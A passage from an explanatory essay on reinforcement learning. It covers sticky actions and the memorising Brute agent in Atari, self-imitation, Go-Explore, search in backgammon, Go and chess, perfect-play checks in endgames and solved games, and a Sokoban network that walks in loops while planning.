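*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has seen. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its result. The Brute follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

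To discourage memorisation, the paper proposes sticky actions. At each time step there is a 25 per cent chance that the game ignores the player's new choice and repeats the previous action. If a plan contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is about 0.3 per cent. The paper compared the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions, giving each 50 million frames of play and averaging the last 100 episodes:

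| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost about 90 per cent or more of its score on both games, while DQN's scores changed little. The Brute had learned a list of moves, whereas DQN had learned to respond to what was on the screen. The comparison shows that a replayed sequence can score twice as much as a trained network and still fail if the timing changes slightly. It doesn't show that DQN overlooked anything in its own runs, because the Brute's record came from the Brute's own play.

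Starting each game with a random number of idle steps is a weaker safeguard than sticky actions, because the game is deterministic after that and methods like the Brute still score well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

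A similar test could clarify Berseth's result on Space Invaders. If the best run still scores well after a few small disturbances, it contains moves that the network could reasonably have learned. If its score collapses, the run depended on exact timing, and relying on it may have been a poor strategy for a policy that takes random actions during training.

### Training on an agent's own best runs

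If agents fail to learn from good runs, one remedy is to train on those runs more heavily. Oh, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), seven years before Berseth's paper. Much like him, they compared an agent's best episodes with its average score. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic) often picked up a key in its best episodes, but its average score showed that it rarely repeated this. The key opens a door to further reward, so the agent also missed the chance to explore beyond the door.

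Their method stores past episodes and compares the return R that followed each action with the network's current estimate of the situation's value, V(s). It then adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

−log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. If the return was higher than the estimate, training makes the action more likely, in proportion to the difference. If the return was lower, the term is zero and the memory has no effect. The method also raises the value estimate towards the higher return, so this difference gradually shrinks.

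Adding self-imitation to A2C raised its median score over 49 Atari games from 96 to 139 per cent of human performance after the same amount of play, and scores improved on 35 of the games. On Montezuma's Revenge, A2C did no better than random play, while the version with self-imitation reached 2,500 points. The improved agent had a store of past experience and made four extra training updates for each ordinary one, but it needed no simulator or human examples. This is stronger evidence that A2C had been wasting its experience than a gap in scores would be, because the improvement is in the trained network's average play.

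The extra data alone does not explain the improvement. When Oh and colleagues gave A2C the same kind of prioritised memory but a different update rule, its median score fell to 47 per cent. This rule gives little weight to past actions that the current policy would rarely take, and they suspect that this stopped the agent learning from its rare successes.

Self-imitation has the same weakness as Berseth's softer measures. Oh and colleagues justify it by arguing that the optimal policy must do at least as well as any return the agent has already achieved, but this is true only in a deterministic environment. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 4, but an agent whose value estimate is 5 will imitate its lucky gambles and ignore the unlucky ones, so self-imitation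 pushes it towards the gamble. The ordinary A2C updates, which continue alongside, push it towards the safe action.

Imitating early successes can also keep an agent from finding better strategies. In one small test world, many agents learned to collect two nearby apples and never went for the more valuable treasure behind a locked door. Only the agent that combined self-imitation with an exploration bonus consistently collected everything. A few Atari agents also got stuck on poor policies, and Oh and colleagues fixed this by reducing the amount of self-imitation. *ExGRPO* (2025), which trains a language model partly on its own earlier correct solutions, worked best when replay made up half of the training data. At 75 per cent, performance fell below that of training without replay.

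Go-Explore, the first section's example of the power of resets, goes further in separating the search for good runs from learning from them. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes how the algorithm groups similar-looking screens and keeps the best action sequence for reaching each group. It picks a group, restores the simulator to that point, explores from there with random actions, and saves anything new or better. This produces high-scoring but fragile runs. In a second phase, a network learns from these runs in a version of the game with sticky actions. It starts near the end of a recorded run, and the starting point moves back as the network improves.

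Ecoffet and colleagues carried out both phases on eleven difficult Atari games. The trained network outscored the recorded runs in seven of them, even though only the network had to cope with sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, the recorded runs scored 24,758 and the network scored 43,791. The network tied on Freeway and did worse on Gravitar, Solaris and Venture. Ecoffet and colleagues give two reasons why a network could beat the recorded runs. The second phase was better at small improvements, and the network learned from ten runs, so it could follow the best one while using information from the others. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, reports that training from a single run on Montezuma's Revenge could fail, while all five attempts with ten runs succeeded.

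Random actions produced these runs, so they are not evidence that a trained agent had overlooked anything. They show that networks can learn good runs and generalise from them, at least when a simulator lets them practise the later parts first. DQN and PPO did not get this kind of practice in Berseth's experiments.

These methods need a good run to start from. Self-imitation never scored on the Atari game Venture because the agent never found a rewarded run to imitate. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful runs and trained networks that succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. Berseth's normalised gap is undefined when an agent finds no reward, because its best experience is then no better than an untrained agent's.

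### Why networks may fail to absorb good experience

One possible cause is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning from new data. This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning because the data keep changing with the policy. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) describes how a network that adapts too closely to its early experience may fail to adopt better behaviour that appears later. Some design changes seem to help, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale.

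*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theoretical account. Each round of training gives the network a slightly different problem, and the weights left over from the previous round may be a poor starting point for it. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding sample weight decay to existing algorithms.

The timing of plasticity loss may also matter. In experiments with noisy observations, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss was greatest very early in training and that noise made it worse. Periodically resetting the network reduced later plasticity loss. The paper distinguishes plasticity loss, which on its own tended to cause a gradual decline in performance, from instability in the network's value estimates, which can cause a sudden collapse.

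Plasticity loss would explain why an agent can keep producing good runs without learning from them, but Berseth didn't measure plasticity, so its link to the gaps he found is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could train DQN on deterministic Space Invaders with and without periodic resets, then compare greedy play with the best recorded run in each case. If resets raise the greedy score towards that of the best run, plasticity loss probably caused part of the gap. A smaller gap alone wouldn't show this, because resets could also narrow the gap by making the best runs worse.

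## Adding search to trained game players, and checking them against perfect play

Search can improve a trained network's play without changing its weights, whereas self-imitation and Go-Explore change how the network learns. A program that has the rules of a board game can use them to simulate future moves before choosing one. Board games also allow a stricter check than Atari does, because a computer can work out perfect play in some positions and some whole games. We can then measure exactly how far a trained player is from the best possible result.

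### Backgammon rollouts

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, ran an early test of rollout in backgammon. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and their program played each one out to the end of the game many times with random dice, using the same network to move for both sides.

They tested three simple networks against TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program playing without lookahead. Alone, the networks lost an average of 0.32 to 0.65 points per game. With rollouts, two of them played about as well as TD-Gammon, and the third won an average of 0.04 points per game, with a standard error of about 0.02.

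Tesauro and Galperin also measured how many points each player gave away per decision on about 800 test positions. Rollouts cut this loss by a factor of 2.5 for a player that moved at random and by 3.2 to 3.9 for the simple networks. For TD-Gammon the factor was 6.6, but they warn against trusting that figure, because TD-Gammon had also produced the grades, which don't count errors that the player and grader share. The larger networks were too slow to finish every simulated game, so the program stopped each one after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached.

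The improvement theorem guarantees some gain from exact rollouts but not its size, and the researchers were surprised by how large it was. The rollouts also took much more computation. The fastest simple networks chose a move in about 0.2 milliseconds on one processor, while their rollout versions took 5 seconds on 32 processors, or about 800,000 times as much processor time.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

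In a rollout, the agent's unimproved policy makes every move after the first. Monte Carlo tree search also improves the later moves, for both players, and spends most of its time on moves that look promising. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and its recent history. It outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and keeps three numbers for each move: the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. One simulation has three steps:

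1. Start from the current position and keep choosing the move with the highest Q + U, until the simulation reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network once on that position to get its value and the probabilities of the moves from it.
3. Go back along the path, add one visit to each move, and include the new value in each average. The sign changes at every turn, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

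The term U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has seldom tried:

U = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves, A and B, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 79 visits and an average value of 0.2, while B has 21 visits and an average of 0.3. The bonuses are about 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B. Adding them to the averages gives A 0.30 and B 0.39, so B gets the next visit. If the averages stay the same, B will have about 1,300 visits after 1,600 simulations. In competitive play, AlphaGo Zero makes the move with the most visits, so it would play B, although the network alone would have played A.

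The search depends on the network's estimates, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5 per cent of that search on the continuations of a single move, partly because the network had given that move about twice the probability of the next one it considered. The improvement theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it assumes exact values.

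### Training the network to copy the search

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself, with the search choosing every move. For each position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's value v and move probabilities p to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

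plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the probabilities towards the search's choices. In the example with two moves, the network would learn to give B a probability of about 0.8 instead of 0.2. The next search would then start from better guesses and could find something better still. Silver and colleagues describe this loop as an approximate form of Howard's policy iteration.

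The loop also tests whether a network can learn to play as well without search as with it, since the network is trained throughout to imitate a stronger player, the same network with search added. In the longer of two runs, this training lasted 40 days and 29 million games. If the network had learned everything that search could find, adding search afterwards would not have improved its play.

### How much search adds

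It made a very large difference. In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had 3,055. The Elo system turns a difference in rating, d, into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent. With a lead of 2,130 points, the full program should lose to its own network about once in 210,000 games. Nobody played that many games, and the figure depends on ratings linked through programs of intermediate strength. The formula came close for a smaller lead. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, gives an expected score of 87 per cent, and AlphaGo Zero won their separate match by 89 games to 11.

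The network alone was still a good player, rated just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. Part of the gap comes from the length of the search, since the network learned from searches of about 0.4 seconds and the tournament allowed more than ten times as long.

Elo ratings assume that if player A beats player B and B beats player C, then A will beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and highly rated Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically against them.

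Chess shows smaller gaps. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search:

| Player | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Best move by the value network | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 2,858 |

By the Elo formula, Leela with search should score about 96 per cent against its own move probabilities and 93 per cent against its own value network. The value-network player already uses the rules a little, because it tries each legal move to see which position results. That single step of lookahead adds 126 Elo points for Leela, so its values contain information about good moves that its move probabilities don't fully reflect.

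Search gives the network a perfect simulator and more computing time. Silver and colleagues list the rules of the game among the knowledge they supplied. The search uses these rules to generate legal moves, work out the position after each one, and score finished games. A search with 1,600 simulations also runs the network roughly 1,600 times, while the network alone runs once. The gap in playing strength therefore doesn't show that the network could have found a better move in a single run.

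The improvement from search gives some evidence about what the network's values track. The search looks for moves that lead to highly valued positions, so if the values had tracked something unrelated to winning, more search would have produced more of that instead of more wins. This evidence is informative in Go because most positions in the search tree are far from the end of the game. Near the end it is weaker, because the search can identify winning lines from the rules alone.

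### Exchanging training for search

Longer training can replace some of this search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had some of these versions play on a 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

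For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. A network with ten times the training and a tree of 10 positions could match one that needed a tree of 150. The exchange stops at a tree of one position, where there is no search left to remove. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. He suggests the two are closer than he expected because search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. But a player has to search again on every move.

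A player's need for search therefore partly reflects how little training it has had. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't establish that training can replace search at the same rate in those games.

Jones also compared his players with MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. His best agents, using a tree of 64 positions, matched MoHex over 128 games. Training an agent to nearly that level on the 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. This shows that a learner of this kind can play almost perfectly from the start of a small game, though a match doesn't test positions that never come up.

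### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to train a network to reproduce the results of search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these 15 billion evaluations. The resulting player chooses the legal move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

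Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with other programs, it scored 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. By the Elo formula, it should score about 9 per cent against that version. It was about as strong as Leela using only its move probabilities, and weaker than Leela using its value network.

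The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. During training, a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five both counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so nothing in the data favoured the faster one. In one game, a smaller version of the model chose a mate in five over a mate in three. That move still won, but the network did not carry a plan from one move to the next, so it could switch to a different one. Sometimes it played without making progress until the game was drawn or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both programs rated all five above 99 per cent.

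The program played as it did because its training data treated all winning moves as equally good and it had no search to keep it on one line of play. An observer who saw only the moves might think that it didn't want to win. The repair used outside help, so the repaired player is not a pure test of play without search.

A second problem was that the network's input contained only the current position. Chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network could not detect whether a position had occurred before. The program therefore set its chance of winning to 50 per cent for any move that would complete a third repetition. It still couldn't predict when an opponent was about to force a repetition.

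Better networks without search already existed by then. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes transformers designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own at a similar size while using less computation. One of the transformers designed for chess finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. The 2024 ratings therefore don't mark the limit of what a network can do in a single run.

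### Chess endgames with known answers

Ratings compare players with each other, so even the highest-rated player may be far from perfect. Nobody knows perfect play for all of chess, but computers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces. They did this by retrograde analysis, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes as working backwards from the end. The computer first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws. The resulting tablebase gives the correct result and the best moves for every position in these endgames.

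Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on all positions with three or four pieces in which a mistake was possible. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong network and a weak one from early in the same training run. Adding up their results for six four-piece endgames, with about 20.6 million positions in total, gives:

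| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Search removed 98.5 per cent of the strong network's mistakes, leaving about one mistake per 29,000 positions. Training mattered too, since the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak network with search. In three-piece endgames, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with it.

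The strong network tended to make more mistakes in rarer kinds of position. When a queen faced a rook, about 2 per cent of its moves in drawn positions were mistakes, and only 3.4 per cent of positions in that endgame were draws. Within an endgame, it also tended to do worse in positions whose distance from the end was uncommon. Too little practice could explain this, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often such positions came up in training.

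Extra search usually helps, but a small amount can amplify an error in the network's values and replace a correct move with a mistake. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, so it played correctly without search. But it also gave a slightly higher value to the position after the king move, and with searches of up to 1,600 simulations the program chose that move instead. With about 2,700 simulations, the tree was deep enough to show the win, and the program went back to the pawn move.

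*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to some five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.3 per cent of won positions and 1.1 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 per cent for Stockfish's network. In endgames with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela made mistakes in more than 3 per cent of positions. These rates are higher than in the earlier study, but Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2,850, so the rates don't describe either program at full strength. In the four sets of positions where they added a search of 400 nodes, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

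Neither study counts a move as a mistake if it only delays a win. A program that kept moving its king back and forth in a won position would still score perfectly. In a real game, either player can claim a draw after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, so enough delays can turn a win into a draw. Ruoss's transformer shows that this is a practical risk. To detect such failures, researchers would have to let the program play each endgame to its conclusion instead of grading one move at a time.

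### Self-play on solved games

In a solved game, researchers can check a player against perfect play from the first move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular bar and try to avoid a poisoned corner. For each agent and board, they checked every move in 60 complete games against an exact solver.

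In Connect Four, the agent's moves agreed with the solver 78.5 per cent of the time, and all 60 games contained at least one disagreement. On randomly generated positions, agreement fell to 59 per cent, although that test covered only 56 positions. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins two turns later than necessary counts as a disagreement even though it doesn't change the result. The 21.5 per cent disagreement rate in full games is therefore not the rate of result-changing mistakes.

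Some of the disagreements did change the result. The first one came at the first or second move on average. In Connect Four, the starting player can force a win only by opening in the centre column, so any other opening move gives up the win. Kong and colleagues also found 814 positions in which the player to move was losing. That player still won in 117 of them, which can only happen if the opponent later makes a mistake that changes the result. Such games harm training, because the program records a lost position as a win and trains the network to rate it highly.

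Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. The best-known example is Nim, where players take objects from one heap at a time and whoever takes the last object wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move loses. The player to move therefore loses with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 but wins with heaps of 1, 2 and 4. Because a small change anywhere can reverse the result, it is hard to learn who is winning from patterns on part of the board. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) argue that such games are a particular challenge for self-play, and give chess positions in which Leela has trouble finding the winning move for a similar reason.

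In Chomp, every departure from perfect play in a won position gives the win to the opponent. The standard agent made such a mistake on 39 per cent of its turns in won positions on a 9 × 10 board, and on 53 per cent on a 10 × 11 board. It gave up the win on the first move in all 60 games on each board. The same method made no mistakes in the square-board games that Kong and colleagues show. Square boards have a simple winning rule, which is to leave two equal arms along the edges and then mirror the opponent's bites.

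Showing the network the last three positions instead of one did not help. Training it partly on the solver's answers helped, although this gave it information that self-play had not supplied. In Connect Four, agreement with the solver rose to 85 per cent, but the agent still played no perfect games. In Chomp, the new agent played perfectly in 34 of 60 games on the 9 × 10 board and in all 60 on the 10 × 11 board. But when Kong and colleagues started the 10 × 11 agent from random positions, it chose a losing move in 6 of the 35 positions it could have won. The solver therefore dominates this agent, even though no opponent could have done better against it in the 60 games from the normal start.

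## A Sokoban network that walks in circles

In the board-game experiments, researchers added search to an already trained network. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban seems to have learned a kind of search during training, and it plays without a simulator. Like the agent in the grid puzzle, it sometimes walks in a loop, and experiments on it help show whether these loops waste time.

### The puzzle and the network

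In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, pushing a box into a corner that is not a target makes the level impossible to solve. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playable area. The player sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban without giving them a model of the game for trying out moves. Their most successful design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its internal state from one move to the next and can continue a calculation it has already started.

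Taufeeque and colleagues retrained this design, with 1.29 million parameters, on two billion steps of play. As in the grid puzzle, the agent loses 0.1 for each step and gains 10 for finishing. It also gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 for pushing it off. (Guez and colleagues give the step penalty as 0.01, which would make the penalty for a loop a tenth as large.) An unsolved level ends after 120 steps.

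The network solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary levels and 76.6 per cent of medium ones. Medium levels are those that a simpler network had failed to solve in ten attempts. For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network with no memory of earlier moves. It had more than twice as many parameters but solved only 97.9 per cent of ordinary levels and 59.4 per cent of medium ones.

### Replacing loops with idle steps

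A network that plans should play better when it has more time. Guez and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's first few moves with idle steps that left the board unchanged. Up to ten idle steps raised the DRC's success rate on medium levels by about 5 per cent, but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

Six idle steps let the retrained network solve an extra 4.7 per cent of levels, and the gain shrank slightly as the number of idle steps rose to 16. The extra levels tended to have longer solutions and to be ones where greedy play failed. Without idle steps, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps earlier than in the successful attempts. That push earned an immediate reward of 1 but could block a later box.

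Taufeeque and colleagues then found that, on medium levels, most loops began in the first five steps of an episode, when the agent still had the whole level to plan. Making the agent idle for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early loops.

They also recorded 13,702 loops, counting overlapping loops as one, and replaced each with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 steps. The median solution in the ordinary training levels is 30 steps long, so in many cases those steps were probably the whole remaining solution.

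This shows that the agent usually didn't need to walk around, but it doesn't show that the agent needed the time. The paths would also have matched if the agent would have taken the same path without any pause. The test suggested earlier, making the agent leave the loop early with its memory intact, would show whether it needed the time.

The agent's behaviour just after the pause is better evidence that time matters. When the agent was about to start an N-step loop and was made to idle for N steps instead, it went the next N steps without looping in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 98.8 per cent after a real loop. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, describes the 82.4 per cent as the share of loops that disappeared, which is slightly too strong because the agent could still have looped later.

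The ResNet almost never looped. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training can therefore remove loops, and would probably have removed them from the DRC if they did much harm. But the ResNet has no memory, so it can get stuck in a loop for good and lose the level, whereas a loop usually lowers the DRC's score by a few tenths of a point. Training therefore penalised loops much more heavily in the ResNet, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether the DRC's loops are useful.

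### Evidence that loops are wasted

If the network paced deliberately to gain time, its internal activity might contain some sign that it was pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for one with a linear probe, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of that activity. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases the probe finds, and has a maximum of 100 per cent.

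A probe for the direction boxes would move scored 86.4 per cent. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored only 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always predicting yes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a loop.

The test has a gap, however. The probes' training data excludes the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then, and most loops start in those steps. The network could also store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. And an agent can gain time to plan without keeping track of its loops, if it has to move before its plan has settled and its moves do no harm.

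A specially built level with one box and two equally good paths to it provides stronger evidence of waste. The agent walked three steps to the right, turned round, and took the path on the left. When the researchers changed the network's internal activity on the first step to favour one path, the agent followed that path directly. The detour added six steps and lowered its score by 0.6 points. The agent could have avoided it by picking either path at random, which required almost no ability it lacked.

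Extra time can also make the agent do worse. In one level, six idle steps led it to a slower solution. In another, from a collection unlike the training levels, it succeeded with up to 16 idle steps but failed with 32 or more.

The two explanations are compatible. The agent may loop whenever it hasn't settled on a plan, which would sometimes prevent a permanent mistake and sometimes only delay a choice between equally good paths. Whether looping is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents failure.

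### How useful a loop has to be

By the simple calculation used for the grid puzzle, a four-step loop pays for itself if it raises the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points. But that calculation leaves out the cost of failure. An agent that gets stuck keeps losing 0.1 per step until the episode ends. Suppose a level takes 30 steps to solve, and ignore the rewards for individual boxes. Solving it returns 10 − 3 = 7, while failing returns −12. With a four-step loop, solving it returns 6.6, and failing still returns −12 because the episode ends after 120 steps either way. If the agent would finish 77 per cent of the time without the loop, its average return is

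0.77 × 7 − 0.23 × 12 = 2.63

With the loop, the network reaches the same average if it finishes 78.7 per cent of the time, so the loop only has to raise its chance of finishing by about 1.7 percentage points.

The scores on medium levels support this correction. As training raised the network's success rate from 47.9 to 76.6 per cent, its average return rose from −0.98 to 4.52, or about 0.19 per percentage point. This is nearly twice what the finishing reward alone would give, though some of the rise may come from faster solutions.

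Discounting changes the result in the other direction. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward of 10 on the thirtieth step is worth only about 4.1 at the start. A four-step delay then reduces the value of everything that follows by about 11 per cent. The same calculation with discounting gives a much higher threshold:

| What the calculation includes | Rise needed for a four-step loop | Rise needed for six steps |
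|---|---|---|
| Step cost and finishing reward | 4 points | 6 points |
| Also the cost of failing | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Also discounting at 0.97 | 10 points | 16 points |

If the agent paused for six steps on every medium level and gained 4.7 points, its undiscounted score would rise, but the discounted return that training was meant to maximise would fall. An evaluator using the undiscounted score could therefore approve of a habit that training should have discouraged.

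But the agent does not loop on every level. The medium set contains 50,000 levels, so if the researchers used all of them, there was about one loop for every four levels. If the agent loops mostly when it is having trouble planning, each loop may help more than a pause on an average level. The replacement test doesn't measure this, because it compares loops with pauses of the same length. To measure how much a loop helps, researchers would need to compare success rates on the same levels with the loop and with neither a loop nor a pause.

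The agent also couldn't choose the idle steps that the experimenters gave it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists only four moves for the same network: up, down, left and right. In most versions of Sokoban, walking into a wall leaves the player in place, which would work as an idle step. Under these rules it would carry the same 0.1 penalty as any other step, so standing still for four steps would lose as much reward as a four-step loop. A rival that gets idle steps without a penalty has an advantage the agent lacked. To do better under the same penalties, the rival would have to plan faster or manage without the extra planning.

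### The best program for a given machine

Whether a loop is a mistake also depends on what we compare it with. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging an agent by its program instead of its individual actions. They contrast four standards:

- Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, given what the agent has observed. It ignores the time needed to work out that action.
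- Calculative rationality requires the agent to find eventually the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But working out how much to think also takes time.
- Bounded optimality requires the best program that the machine can run.

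A program that runs on a machine M is bounded-optimal in an environment if no other program M can run has a higher expected return there. This definition already accounts for time spent thinking, because a slow program acts late. It also doesn't require a sequence of actions that no program on M could produce reliably.

For the Sokoban network, the machine is the DRC design, which makes three passes through three layers before each move, and the program is the set of weights. The environment includes the mix of levels. For almost any level where the agent loops, we can write down a shorter list of moves afterwards. But weights that produced the shorter list on that level might fail on others. The best set of weights could therefore make the agent loop sometimes, even though the best route through any one level contains no loop.

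The failed pacing probe counts more against metalevel rationality than against bounded optimality. An agent that decides how long to think would probably need some internal measure of whether its plan is ready. A bounded-optimal program could instead follow a fixed habit of making harmless moves while its plan is unsettled, if no other program the network could run did better on average.

Limited computation does not excuse every mistake, though. To show that an agent is not bounded-optimal, we need a better program for the same machine. Guez and colleagues came close to providing one when they trained a very similar DRC directly on medium levels. It solved 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 76.6 per cent for the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on ordinary levels. The weights of Taufeeque's network are therefore probably far from the best for medium levels, where the researchers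 recorded its loops.

The network already solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary levels, which leaves much less room for improvement there. Its habits may suit those levels and carry over badly to harder ones. Comparing how often the two networks loop on the same medium levels would help show whether looping is a flaw. If the better network rarely loops, the other's loops are probably a weakness of its weights, but if both loop equally often, looping may be a good use of this architecture.

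### How the network builds a plan

The argument that the loops are useful depends on the network planning while it walks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* examined this in a separately trained DRC. The researchers used probes to predict, for every square, how the agent would next enter it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. These predictions often formed a connected route. When the agent was forced to stay still for five steps, which gave the network 15 passes through its layers, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved.

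*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of whether the agent uses these plans, run on 200 levels where it could take a short or a long path to the boxes. The researchers added a signal for "never step here" to the short path and a direction signal at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent for random signals. The plans also became readable at about the same stage of training as extra time began to help.

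Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in the network that walks in loops. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly matches the board. In 59 of these channels, the numbers represent planned paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square.

The network builds a path in several stages:

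1. It marks the first moves next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, about one square for each pass through a layer.
3. At a wall, it produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. Another route can then grow in its place.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

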